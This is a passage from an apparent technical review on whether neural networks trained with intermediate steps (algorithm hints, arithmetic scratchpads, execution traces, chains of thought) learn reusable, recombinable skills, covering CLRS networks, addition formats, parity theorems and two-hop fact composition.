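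A third possibility is that the network finds a shortcut to the answer and treats the hints as a separate task. In insertion sort the last hint is the answer, yet Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that their hint-trained network had trouble relating the pointers it predicted as hints to those it gave as output. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the official CLRS network for 1,000 steps, a tenth of the usual number, and the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely moved. They then applied the output decoder early, to 64 lists of 16 numbers. After four processing steps, half of the lists were sorted. Insertion sort finished none of them before step 14, so the network was sorting by some other method.

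Networks trained without hints also take shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues trained one that scored over 98 on finding bridges. They then tested it on 1,000 pairs of graphs, each graph made of two dense clusters. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the clusters and was therefore a bridge. In the other, a second edge also joined them, so neither edge was a bridge. The network classified the original edge correctly in both graphs for only seven pairs, when guessing would be expected to succeed for about 250. Most bridges in the benchmark lie on chains that stick out from the rest of the graph, and the network had probably learned to recognize those chains. A high score on larger graphs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the algorithm, whether or not it was trained with hints.

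### Executing the steps exactly

If the problem is how networks carry out hinted steps, a network that carries them out exactly should benefit from hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built one in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. After each step, their network rounds every node and edge to one of a small fixed set of states, which removes small errors before they build up. Each node accepts a message from only one neighbor. The network keeps quantities such as edge weights separate from the states, and can add them, move them, and use them to choose between neighbors.

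Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network with hints on six problems, including depth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, using graphs of at most 16 nodes. It solved every test graph, the largest of which had 1,600 nodes. On depth-first search at that size, an earlier network trained with hints got 23 percent of the nodes right and solved no graph completely. As with recursive execution traces, only a finite number of situations can arise, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check them all and guarantee correct results for graphs of any size.

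Hints were essential to this result. Without them, the discrete network never scored perfectly, even on breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of their distance from the start. It used its states to label the distances and failed on nodes farther away than it had states for. Rounding was also essential. Without it, the network did no better than older ones. But rounding is not enough by itself. Mahdavi and colleagues had tried several forms of it in ordinary graph networks, with and without hints, and saw no improvement.

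Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same approach to insertion sort, with a trace that includes every swap. Their network trained on lists of 16 numbers and then sorted every test list of 64 and 128. This required building in a lot of knowledge of the algorithm. They arranged the numbers in a chain, supplied the result of each comparison, and trained one extra node to output whether the current number still had to move. Without the training signal for that node, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16, although it still received the correct states and values for every step. Detailed step supervision can therefore fail completely if it omits one decision that the network does not learn on its own.

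### One network for many algorithms

Many textbook algorithms share subroutines, so a network that learns several of them might store the common parts once. Ibarz and colleagues trained a single processor on all 30 CLRS algorithms with hints, giving each algorithm its own encoders and decoders. On average it matched networks trained on one algorithm each, though it did better on some algorithms and worse on others. This shows that one set of weights can hold 30 procedures, but it may store them separately, with little shared between them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network also kept its perfect scores when it learned its six problems together, but it too may store them separately.

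Training one network on several algorithms seems to help most when their steps are alike. In *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the algorithms' intermediate states on the same graphs. Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford shared 75 percent of their states, while depth-first search shared only 30 percent with either. Their network's early layers serve all the algorithms and its later layers split into branches, with a search procedure used to choose which algorithms stay together. This procedure grouped breadth-first search with Bellman-Ford, and Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of edges connecting a graph, with Dijkstra's. On 12 graph algorithms, the branching network scored 3.7 percent higher on average than a single network shared by all of them.

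An algorithm does not always benefit most from training with others in its category. *Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes a network that can draw on examples from other algorithms, with attention weights that record how much it uses each. The network drew most on an algorithm from the same category in only four cases. For heapsort, it drew most on an algorithm for selecting activities. Training these cross-category pairs together still gave better results than training each algorithm alone, so a gain from joint training does not by itself show that two algorithms share a subroutine.

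The most direct test of reuse comes from an older paper, *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?* (2021). Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues trained a processor on the steps of one algorithm, then trained it on a related one using only the answers. They used Prim's algorithm to help with Dijkstra's, since both repeatedly take the best node from a queue and differ mainly in how they rank nodes. They also used the widest path, which maximizes the smallest edge weight on the path, to help with the most reliable path, which maximizes the product of the weights. The table shows the percentage of wrong pointers on graphs of 100 nodes, after training on graphs of 20 nodes, for the more flexible of their two networks.

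| How the network learned the second algorithm | Dijkstra | Most reliable path |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 38.8 | 76.0 |
| With the first algorithm's processor, frozen | 89.5 | 67.2 |
| With the first algorithm's processor, then further training | 96.2 | 77.4 |
| With the frozen processor and a new one side by side | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| Together with the first algorithm | 28.2 | 26.7 |

Starting from the trained processor made Dijkstra's algorithm much harder to learn and helped little with finding the most reliable path. Training on both algorithms together sharply reduced errors in finding the most reliable path. The gain on Dijkstra's algorithm was within the variation between types of graph, and the simpler network did worse on Dijkstra's with joint training than when trained from scratch. The steps of a related algorithm can therefore help a network while it trains on both, without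 giving it a skill it can reuse later. NPI could reuse its frozen sorting program because it could call the program by name, which these networks cannot do.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a processor on Prim's algorithm, Dijkstra's algorithm and depth-first search together, hoping it would keep only what the three had in common. It was hardly any better as a starting point for learning to find the most reliable path, with 75.8 percent of pointers wrong. They note that the processor may still have learned the shared subroutine, and that the new encoder may have failed to learn the form of input the processor needed.

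## Arithmetic with written working

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary transformers to write out a calculation in a scratchpad before giving the answer. The same next-token training covers both the working and the answer, so they didn't need a program memory, a stack or separate decoders for the steps.

### Adding 29 and 57

The scratchpad for 29 + 57 follows the method that children learn in school. The digit after "C:" is the carry.

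| Line of the scratchpad | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | Copy the problem, with nothing carried yet |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0 |
| 0 8 6 | Put the last carry in front |

The model then gives the answer, 86. Each line contains the digits still to be added, the answer so far and the carry, so the next line depends only on the one before it. A transformer that answers directly must do the whole sum in a fixed number of layers. With a scratchpad, it can do more computation on longer problems and look up earlier results in the text.

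Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models learned to add with a scratchpad, while models trained only on answers failed at every size. The scratchpad models also showed length generalization, though only to sums with nine and ten digits. Their performance on these longer sums improved steadily with size, while the answer-only models failed completely.

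Scratchpads also helped models evaluate polynomials by having them write down the value of each term before adding the terms. An 8-billion-parameter model got 50.7 percent right with a scratchpad and 31.8 percent without one. Nye and colleagues suggested that a model might one day use addition learned in one task to evaluate polynomials in another, but didn't test this.

One experiment tested whether scratchpad training improves addition when the model can't write anything down. Models trained on addition scratchpads were trained further to give only the answer, and they did no better than models that had never seen any working. Practice with carrying had not given them a skill they could use without writing, so the benefit seems to depend on producing the steps at test time.

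### Fewer examples, more tokens

Pretrained models may already know something about addition. To rule this out, Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a network of 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits (*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, 2023). They compared four ways of writing a sum such as 128 + 367.

| Format | What the model writes | Examples needed for perfect addition | Tokens per example |
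|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | Just over 85 percent correct after 10,000 | 13 |
| Reversed | 594 | 2,500 to 4,000 or more | 15 |
| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Each column's sum in full, such as 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, with the remaining digits and the answer so far, then 495 | 1,000 | 281 |

The range for the reversed format reflects a difference between two of their comparisons.

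The reversed format fixed most of the plain format's problems, even though it contains no intermediate steps. The first digit of 495 depends on every digit of both numbers, because a carry could come from any column, while the last digit depends on only two. A model that writes the last digit first can work through the columns in order, much like the LSTM that Reed and de Freitas trained on reversed and aligned numbers.

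Scratchpads reduce the number of examples a model needs but make each example longer. To reach perfect addition, the detailed format took 1,000 examples of 281 tokens each, or 281,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for the simplified format and at most about 60,000 for the reversed format. Reversing the digits is therefore the better choice if the goal is to minimize training tokens.

Written steps help most when they are easier than the original problem. Lee and colleagues found limited improvement from scratchpads for sines and square roots, which used standard approximation methods whose steps involve powers and division. For subtraction, they tried two scratchpads. In one, the model subtracted column by column and corrected the sign at the end. In the other, it first had to identify the larger number, and it did considerably worse, mostly because it got that step wrong.

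Learning from fewer examples is not evidence of reuse, because these test problems all resembled the training problems. Each scratchpad gives the model several column sums to learn from, so the model could learn faster even if it learned each column separately. With enough examples, the models also reached full accuracy when the written digits or carries were random.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues gives better evidence about reuse. They removed the digit 5 from one column of the training sums and left it in the other two. Models trained on reversed answers then got 66 percent of sums right when the 5 was in the ones column, 94 percent when it was in the tens and 85 percent when it was in the hundreds. The models had partly learned to treat a digit the same way in every column, without any written steps.

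Lee and colleagues also measured how easily a trained model learned to add numbers one digit longer. In the reversed and scratchpad formats, this took between 1,000 and 5,000 new examples, whatever the starting length, whereas the plain format needed more for each extra digit. When they fine-tuned models trained on three-digit sums only on four-digit sums, the plain model lost the ability to do shorter sums but the detailed scratchpad model did not, as one would expect if it kept using the same column procedure. But models trained on detailed scratchpads had trouble switching to other formats. What they had learned about addition was tied to one way of writing it, which fits the experiment by Nye and colleagues, where scratchpad practice did not improve direct answers.

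### Why longer problems fail

Training with the detailed scratchpad did not enable the network to add numbers longer than those in training. Lee and colleagues trained it on sums with up to three digits, then tested it on 8465 + 3541. It copied the first number as 8, 4, 6, recorded its length as three digits and added the remaining columns. Even when given the full correct working, which ended in the digits 2, 0, 0, 6 with a carry of 1, it output 1206 instead of 12006. The network correctly added the digits it had copied but had no way of handling a fourth column.

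Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found a similar limit in a much larger model. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on scratchpads for multiplication, for logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and for choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two that are next to each other. GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed entirely on larger ones. For multiplication, they continued training for 40 passes through the data, at a cost of $40,000, and saw no improvement on the larger problems.

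To see what had gone wrong, Dziri and colleagues checked whether each intermediate value was correct and whether it followed from the values before it. Wrong values came more often from correct calculations on wrong inputs than from miscalculations. In one set of four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size held out of training, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers had at least one mistake in their working. Partial calculations in the problems that models got right were also more common in the training data than those in the problems they got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models mostly match fragments of calculations from their training data.

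The correct answers after faulty working are the best evidence for this, because they show that the model often didn't get its answer from the steps it wrote. The calculations on wrong inputs are more ambiguous, because a reusable multiplication step would also give a wrong result if an earlier step produced the wrong number.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors would defeat transformers on long problems even if each step were nearly reliable. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let c be the greatest chance that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step. A model can be right after n steps either because it was right before and made no mistake, or because it was wrong and recovered. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

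sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c) sₙ₋₁ + c

With no recovery, c is zero and the best possible result is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90 percent, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows chains about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Recovery matters even more, because it keeps the bound from falling below c/(c + ε), however long the chain gets. If ε and c are both 1 percent, the bound is 57 percent after 100 steps and never falls below 50 percent.

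A model that fails on long problems may therefore still have learned a reusable step. But compounding errors can't explain why the small network kept dropping the fourth digit, since it made the same mistake at the start of the problem rather than accumulating random ones.

Dziri and colleagues assumed that models would rarely recover from errors, which was more reasonable for the models of early 2023 than it is now. *CWM* describes training in which the model could write up to 64,000 tokens for a math problem and received a reward for a correct answer. The resulting model solved 76 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. In one programming example, it predicts the results of test cases, runs them and compares the results with its predictions. If one step in a hundred went permanently wrong, solutions with thousands of steps would almost never succeed. A model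 that checks its work can fix some of its errors, so it can exceed the limit that the formula suggests.

### Scratchpads that extend to longer numbers

Some failures on longer problems come from how the scratchpad is written. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, modeled their scratchpad on the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each line copies the previous one with a few small changes.

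For 4324 + 139, the first line of working is 432e+13j(1,3). The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column the model is adding, so e is 4 and j is 9. The brackets hold the carry, 1, and the answer so far, 3. The next line is 43c+1d(0,63). The model has dropped the finished column, moved the markers one place to the left and added 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. It doesn't need to count the digits, because it continues until none are left.

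Hou and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million parameters on numbers of up to 50 digits. It then added 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy and multiplied them by one- or three-digit numbers with about 97 percent accuracy. They also trained it to carry out stochastic gradient descent, a method for fitting a model to data one example at a time. After training on up to 50 examples, it was over 95 percent accurate with 80, allowing for small rounding errors. A model that gave the final result directly did much worse.

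The scratchpad generalized best when the model represented position with Hard-ALiBi, a design already known to help transformers copy long strings. In the addition model, 6 of the 16 attention heads in each layer could attend only to the nearest one to six tokens, and the others had no information about position except the order of the text. At test time the model could also attend only to the latest 500 tokens, which is a few lines of working on a 100-digit sum. This kept most of the history out of the current step, as in the recursive networks that had no access to earlier calls.

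These results show that scratchpad training can produce length generalization, but they don't overturn the findings on GPT-3. Hou and colleagues kept one of the two numbers in each multiplication at a fixed length, whereas Dziri and colleagues tested wider and deeper calculations. Accuracy on long sums also varied considerably between training runs with different random starting weights.

Hou and colleagues then tried ten randomly generated Turing machines, training a separate model on each to predict the next state of the tape. The models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. This suggests that the approach is not limited to arithmetic, although the models predicted only one step, so errors could not build up.

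### Borrowing length from a related task

A model can also learn to handle longer problems in one task by training on longer problems in related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits. Models trained only on this task failed on longer sums, but the best models that also trained on two related tasks with up to 32 digits could add numbers of about that length. The related tasks were adding each column while ignoring carries and marking where carries occur. Their outputs are close to the two quantities in the simplified scratchpad, but here the model learns to produce them as separate tasks.

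Longer inputs alone did not have this effect, since addition did not improve beyond 16 digits when the second task was to copy the first of the two numbers. Practicing column sums and carries together also worked better than practicing either one. Similarly, models trained to reverse a string and swap its upper and lower case, using strings of up to 16 characters, could handle longer strings if they had practiced the two operations separately on strings of up to 32.

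This is good evidence of transfer, because what the models learned about length in one task changed how they performed another. It is not evidence of recombination, because the models had already seen the combined task on short strings. The effect was unreliable. Some training runs showed little transfer, and within a single run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell repeatedly. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, a length neither task had covered.

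Cai, Lee and colleagues looked for shared components by replacing each attention head's output with its average and measuring how much performance on each task dropped. For reversed addition and subtraction, the two tasks relied on more similar heads at the points in training when more length generalization transferred between them. This correlation suggests a shared mechanism, but they did not test whether activity moved from one task to the other would serve the same function.

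In all but one of these arithmetic experiments, the models trained on answers alone, without written steps, and still transferred what they had learned. In the other, learning to multiply by 3 with a chain of thought helped models trained on sums of up to 8 digits to add longer numbers. Pretraining on ordinary text can also help. When Cai, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from a small language model's pretraining, the later checkpoints generalized better to longer sums and larger mazes. Training on related tasks may therefore produce reusable skills with or without written steps.

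### Predicting the state of a program

A computer can automatically produce a scratchpad for any program it runs, so people don't have to design one for each task. Nye and colleagues trained a model with 137 billion parameters to write out the lines of a Python program in the order the lines run, each followed by the values of the variables. On simple generated programs, it predicted the result correctly 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a model that answered directly.

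Programs written by people were harder. With only 374 training problems, the scratchpad model solved 5.1 percent of test problems and the direct model solved 10.3 percent. After Nye and colleagues added about 17,000 programs that the model had written to the training data, the scratchpad model's score rose to 17.3 percent, while the direct model's fell to 5.1 percent. One possible reason is that a trace shows what each line does, so the model can learn from it even when the program is faulty.

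They next trained the model on about 9 million single lines of code, each with the values of the variables before and after, and then on the traces of whole programs. This raised its score from 17.3 to 23.4 percent. Practice on single lines had improved its performance on whole programs, which bears directly on reuse, although the model also saw how lines fit together in the later training on traces.

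Training the model to run programs did not make it better at writing them. After training on traces, including a further 670,000 from a programming website, it solved 54 percent of a set of programming problems, while the original model solved 62 percent.

*CWM*, the 2025 report on Meta's Code World Model, describes the same kind of training on a far larger scale and includes a test that isolates the effect of the traces. The researchers trained several 8-billion-parameter models identically on 6 trillion tokens, then varied the data for the next trillion. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. The first two tasks use short Python functions, and the third uses real bug reports from software projects.

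| Data added in the last trillion tokens | Predict a function's output | Find an input that gives a stated output | Fix a reported bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and execution traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and records of software agents at work | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Adding traces raised accuracy by 29 points on predicting outputs, the task that traces teach most directly. The gain was 6 points on finding inputs, which requires reasoning about the same functions in reverse, and there was no gain on fixing bugs. The improvement in the last row came from records of agents editing code and running tests, which is much closer to fixing bugs. The skill learned from traces transferred only to a closely related task, at least in models of this size that had no reinforcement learning.

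Other research has had similarly mixed results. *Debugging code world models* (2026) cites 2025 studies in which traces of human-written functions made performance worse, or models wrote long, accurate traces but improved little at generating code. One suggested explanation is that models learn the format of a trace rather than what the program does.

If skills are tied to a format, it may help to write the traces in the language the model normally reasons in. The CWM researchers had another model rewrite 75 million traces as ordinary explanations, hoping this would make the knowledge easier to use elsewhere. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also trains on traces rewritten in ordinary language. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), a model adds print statements only at meaningful points in a program, then turns the output into a chain of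 thought.

*ExecVerify* (2026) turns each program trace into questions about which part of the program runs next and what values the variables hold, and rewards the model for correct answers. The model still learns from the program's intermediate states, but without having to reproduce the trace.

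## Parity problems: how few training tasks can suffice

The parity of a group of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In the hidden parity problem, a learner sees strings of random bits, each labeled with the parity of the bits at certain positions. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings without being told which positions count. The problem is artificial, but it lets researchers prove how much a trace helps and count how many training tasks a model needs.

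### Why a partly correct guess is no better than a wrong one

Suppose the strings have six bits and the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4. The string 101101 has ones at all three, an odd number, so its label is 1. A learner that has found only positions 1 and 3 predicts the label correctly half the time, because the bit at position 4 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A rule based on the irrelevant positions 2 and 5 is also right half the time. The learner can't tell from accuracy that the first rule is closer, so it has to try whole subsets. There are 20 subsets of three positions here, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 positions out of 64.

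Each example can also include a trace of the running parity, which gives the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, then of all three. For 101101 the trace is 1, 0, 1. The first entry always equals the bit at position 1 but matches each of the other bits only half the time, so a few examples are enough to find that position. The second entry is 1 whenever the first entry differs from the bit at position 3, so the learner again has only six positions to check. With 32 hidden positions out of 64, the learner has at most 32 × 64 = 2,048 candidates to check.

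The answers alone do contain enough information. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the hidden positions from roughly as many examples as there are bits. The difficulty is for gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments. If N is the number of possible subsets and F² limits the average squared size of the model's own gradient, then

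variance of the loss gradient across subsets ≤ F² / N

When N is 1.8 × 10¹⁸, the gradient is almost identical whichever subset is correct, and tiny errors in computing it can hide the difference.

### Hard problems that steps make easy

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved the first guarantee that a neural network can learn such a problem when it has the steps. Half of the d bits in their problem are hidden. The trace gives the parity of each pair of hidden bits, then combines those results in pairs until one remains. A simple recurrent network can learn from these traces with a number of updates that is polynomial in d. With answers alone, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates to do much better than guessing. (This negative result does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which can learn parity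 from specially constructed starting weights.)

The guarantee also extends to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Such a computation breaks down into a polynomial number of logic gates, and the trace lists each gate's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned efficiently from answers alone.

The guarantee assumes that every intermediate result has a correct label and that the network is trained with teacher forcing, meaning it receives the correct earlier results when it predicts the next one. At test time the network has to use its own predictions, but the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error probabilities at the individual steps. Whoever writes the traces must already know the hidden positions, so the theorem concerns teaching a known solution.

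In practice, the gap appears even on short inputs. Wies and colleagues found that a transformer the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, easily learned 32-bit problems when trained with intermediate steps, but had learned nothing after 2 million updates without them. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained with a chain of thought computed parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits. Models trained only on answers got 66 percent right at 8 bits and did no better than chance on longer strings.

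Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn hidden parity in a single update with teacher forcing, given somewhat more than d² examples. In a second theorem, the network works from its own intermediate results during training and needs log₂ k updates for k hidden bits, or five for 32 bits. The loss still compares each result with the correct one, and a filter blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry some information. In experiments on 64-bit strings with 32 hidden positions, networks trained with teacher forcing or the filter solved the problem. A network trained only on answers failed, and so did one trained with step labels but without teacher forcing or the filter.

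The design of this network matters to the question of reusable skills because the network didn't have to learn the parity operation. Kim and Suzuki built in a fixed function that turns the average of two values into their parity, so the network only had to learn which two earlier values to combine at each step.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond parity to any fixed rule that reads the text so far and produces the next token. Applying the rule T times gives a trace whose last token is the answer. Let V be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. With answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to V × T. The paper shows that with traces it grows at most in proportion to V × log T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive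 Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) then proved that with traces the number need not depend on T if V is finite.

The larger benefit is in computing time. One simple kind of rule takes a weighted sum of the last d bits and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold. A learner can use linear programming to find suitable weights from traces in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method works from answers alone if certain cryptographic problems, such as inverting RSA encryption, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

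Joshi and colleagues assume that the learner sees complete traces, that a single rule produced all of them, and that fitting one step at a time is easy. They also assume that the same rule applies at every step, so a kind of reuse within the task is built into the theory.

Correct traces are not always enough. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) consider two sources that always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. If each source covers a different part of the problems, and the learner can't tell which part a new problem belongs to, learning can become intractable again under cryptographic assumptions, even when every training trace is labelled with its source. The theorems therefore require steps that are consistent in style as well as correct.

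Models can keep the benefit after they stop writing the steps, though this seems to depend on how training removes them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, the accuracy of models trained with a chain fell to chance when the researchers erased it. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) shortens the chain gradually during training, and proves that a simplified transformer can learn to give the parity directly. Nye and colleagues saw no such benefit for addition when they trained scratchpad models to give only the answer.

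These theorems all concern step prediction (a separate line of theory compares step reward with outcome reward) and learning one task at a time. A network that has learned positions 1, 3 and 4 can label new strings correctly, but if the hidden positions change to 2, 3 and 6, it will be right only half the time. The theorems establish that a task is learnable, but not that the learner can recombine what it learned to handle a subset that was absent from training.

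### From a few tasks to Dᵀ tasks

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this by treating each hidden subset as a separate task. Their model reads worked examples for one subset, followed by a new string, and has to infer the subset from the examples. They trained it on some subsets and tested it on others. When the trace is a running parity, a task has T steps, one for each hidden bit, and the choice at each step is which of D bits to include.

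Their theorem applies to any family of Dᵀ tasks built in this way. Suppose training draws n tasks uniformly and independently, with

n ≥ D ln(100DT)

and the learner then sees ℓ worked examples of a new task, with

ℓ ≥ 2 ln(100Tn) / c²

Here c is the smallest total variation distance between any two choices at the same step, a measure of how easily the two can be told apart from examples. For parity, c is 1/2. By the theorem, there is a learner that misidentifies the new task with probability at most 2 percent, in the limit of unlimited examples per training task.

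Ten choices at each of four steps give 10,000 possible tasks. The bound is 10 × ln 4,000 ≈ 82.9, so 83 training tasks are enough. A fifth step multiplies the number of possible tasks by ten, but 86 training tasks are enough. With four steps, the learner also needs 84 worked examples of each new parity task.

The bound comes from counting how many random tasks it takes for every choice to appear at every position. With D = 10 and T = 4, there are 40 pairs of a choice and a position. A random task misses any given pair with probability 0.9, so 83 tasks all miss it with probability 0.9⁸³, or about 0.00016. Multiplying by 40 gives a chance of at most 0.6 percent that any pair is missing. In general, the chance with n tasks is below DT e^(−n/D), and setting this expression to 1 percent and solving for n gives the bound.

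The proof needs only this coverage, so the tasks don't have to be sampled randomly. Ten hand-picked tasks would be enough, with the first using choice 1 at every step, the second using choice 2, and so on. But a network trained on those ten tasks could memorize ten templates. The learner in the proof can't do this, because it treats each position separately, listing the operations seen there and picking the one that fits the new examples. The theorem therefore shows that the training data contain enough information for recombination, but not that a transformer will use it.

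In the experiments, transformers often generalized from few training tasks. With 15-bit strings, 122 training tasks were enough for over 95 percent accuracy on unseen subsets, both with three hidden bits (455 possible subsets) and with seven (6,435). The theorem's bounds for these cases are 127 and 139 tasks, respectively. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity could also identify the hidden position in use at each step, with 91 to 100 percent accuracy. This suggests that the model first identifies which bit to include and then includes it, but the experiments did not test this by altering that activity.

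Abedsoltan and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic tasks where each step adds or multiplies. A model trained on a few hundred tasks generalized across a family of more than 33 million. In chains of translations between languages, however, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to T rather than log T, possibly because errors accumulated.

Without chains of thought, models did only slightly better than chance on unseen subsets of two bits out of ten, however many tasks they trained on. This is weak evidence about recombination, because the models had not learned even the training tasks and also struggled with new strings from the subsets they had trained on. Pruthi and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a model can learn its training tasks and still fail to recombine their parts. Their answer-only models got 90 to 100 percent of new strings right on the chains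 of letter substitutions they had trained on, but scored zero on held-out chains.

### What the training tasks have to cover

Even after training on many tasks, a model can fail on new ones, depending on which tasks were left out. Using tasks with three hidden bits out of ten, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed from training every task that used bit 5 at the second step. Accuracy on those tasks was 45.6 percent, about chance, although training still included tasks that used bit 5 at the first or third step. When they instead removed every task containing both bit 4 and bit 6, accuracy on the removed tasks was 96.2 percent.

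The model could therefore combine choices it had never seen together, but it couldn't move a choice to a new position. It had learned something like "include bit 5 at step three" rather than a general ability to include bit 5. For the family of 10,000 tasks, the model would have to learn 40 skills instead of ten, which is still a small number, but each skill would be less flexible.

Coverage is also a matter of degree. Pruthi and colleagues measured it for chains of k operations as

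D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

where P(Tⱼ) gives the frequency of each operation at position j. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the training and test frequencies match, and infinite if the test uses an operation at a position where it never appeared in training. Accuracy fell steadily as this measure rose, even in models trained on intermediate outputs. Neighboring pairs mattered less. With the random substitutions, step-by-step models coped well with changes in how often pairs occurred, except in extreme cases where pairs were missing from training.

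Answer-only models, which relied on training chains equivalent to the held-out ones, often needed more than one equivalent. In one test, each function had seven equivalent versions, and the models had to train on four or five of them to handle the rest. Equivalent chains could also lead step-by-step models to produce wrong intermediate outputs. On ordinary string functions, these models sometimes made such errors and still gave the right final answer. This never happened with the substitutions, which had no equivalent chains.

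A model can sometimes learn to use an operation in a chain without training on it at every position, or in any chain. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes models whose training included one string operation, such as reversing or removing duplicates, only in single-step problems. Models that used chains of thought applied it accurately in nine-step sequences, while those without them did poorly. Training on an operation alone may keep a model from tying it to a particular position in a longer sequence. The parity models had no such training, since bit 5 always appeared as part of a three-step task.

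## Two-hop facts: new combinations of known relations

A one-hop fact links two things by a relation, as in "Paris is the capital of France". Combining it with "France is in Europe" gives the two-hop fact that the country whose capital is Paris is in Europe. France, which links the two one-hop facts, is called the bridge entity. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared models that learn only the answers to two-hop questions with models that also learn to write the bridge entity. Unlike parity problems, where the input contains every bit the model needs, these questions require the model to store thousands of facts in its weights and find the right two.

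A question consists of a starting entity and two relations, e₁, r₁ and r₂. The bridge entity is e₂ and the answer is e₃.

### What is new in the test questions

Yao and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each linking it to another entity chosen at random, for a total of 40,000 one-hop facts. They split these facts into two groups, one with 95 percent of them and the other with 5 percent. The model trains on all 40,000 facts individually, but its two-hop training examples use only facts from the larger group.

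The in-distribution test uses new two-hop questions about facts from the larger group, while the out-of-distribution test uses questions that combine two held-back facts. The latter resembles the SCAN test in which networks were trained on the command "jump" only by itself and then tested on "jump twice".

Nearly all the relation pairs in the out-of-distribution test should also occur in training, because the split divides facts, not relations. With 200 relations, there are 40,000 ordered pairs. The main experiment has 7.2 two-hop training examples for each fact in the larger group, or about 273,600 in total, which is nearly seven for every pair. By chance, only about one pair in a thousand would be missing. Yao and colleagues nevertheless say that the test's relation pairs never occur in training. A later version of the paper, *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*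 (ICLR 2026), likewise attributes the failure of answer-only models to "unseen compositional patterns".

Almost every test question therefore uses a familiar pair of relations, but the model has never used either fact as part of a longer question.

### Training on answers alone

The comparison builds on work by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), who generated their facts in the same way. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, they trained an eight-layer transformer to give e₃ immediately. The model had fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2 percent. When they kept training for around 50 times as long, that accuracy rose to almost 100 percent, a kind of delayed generalization called grokking. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions was still zero after 2 million steps.

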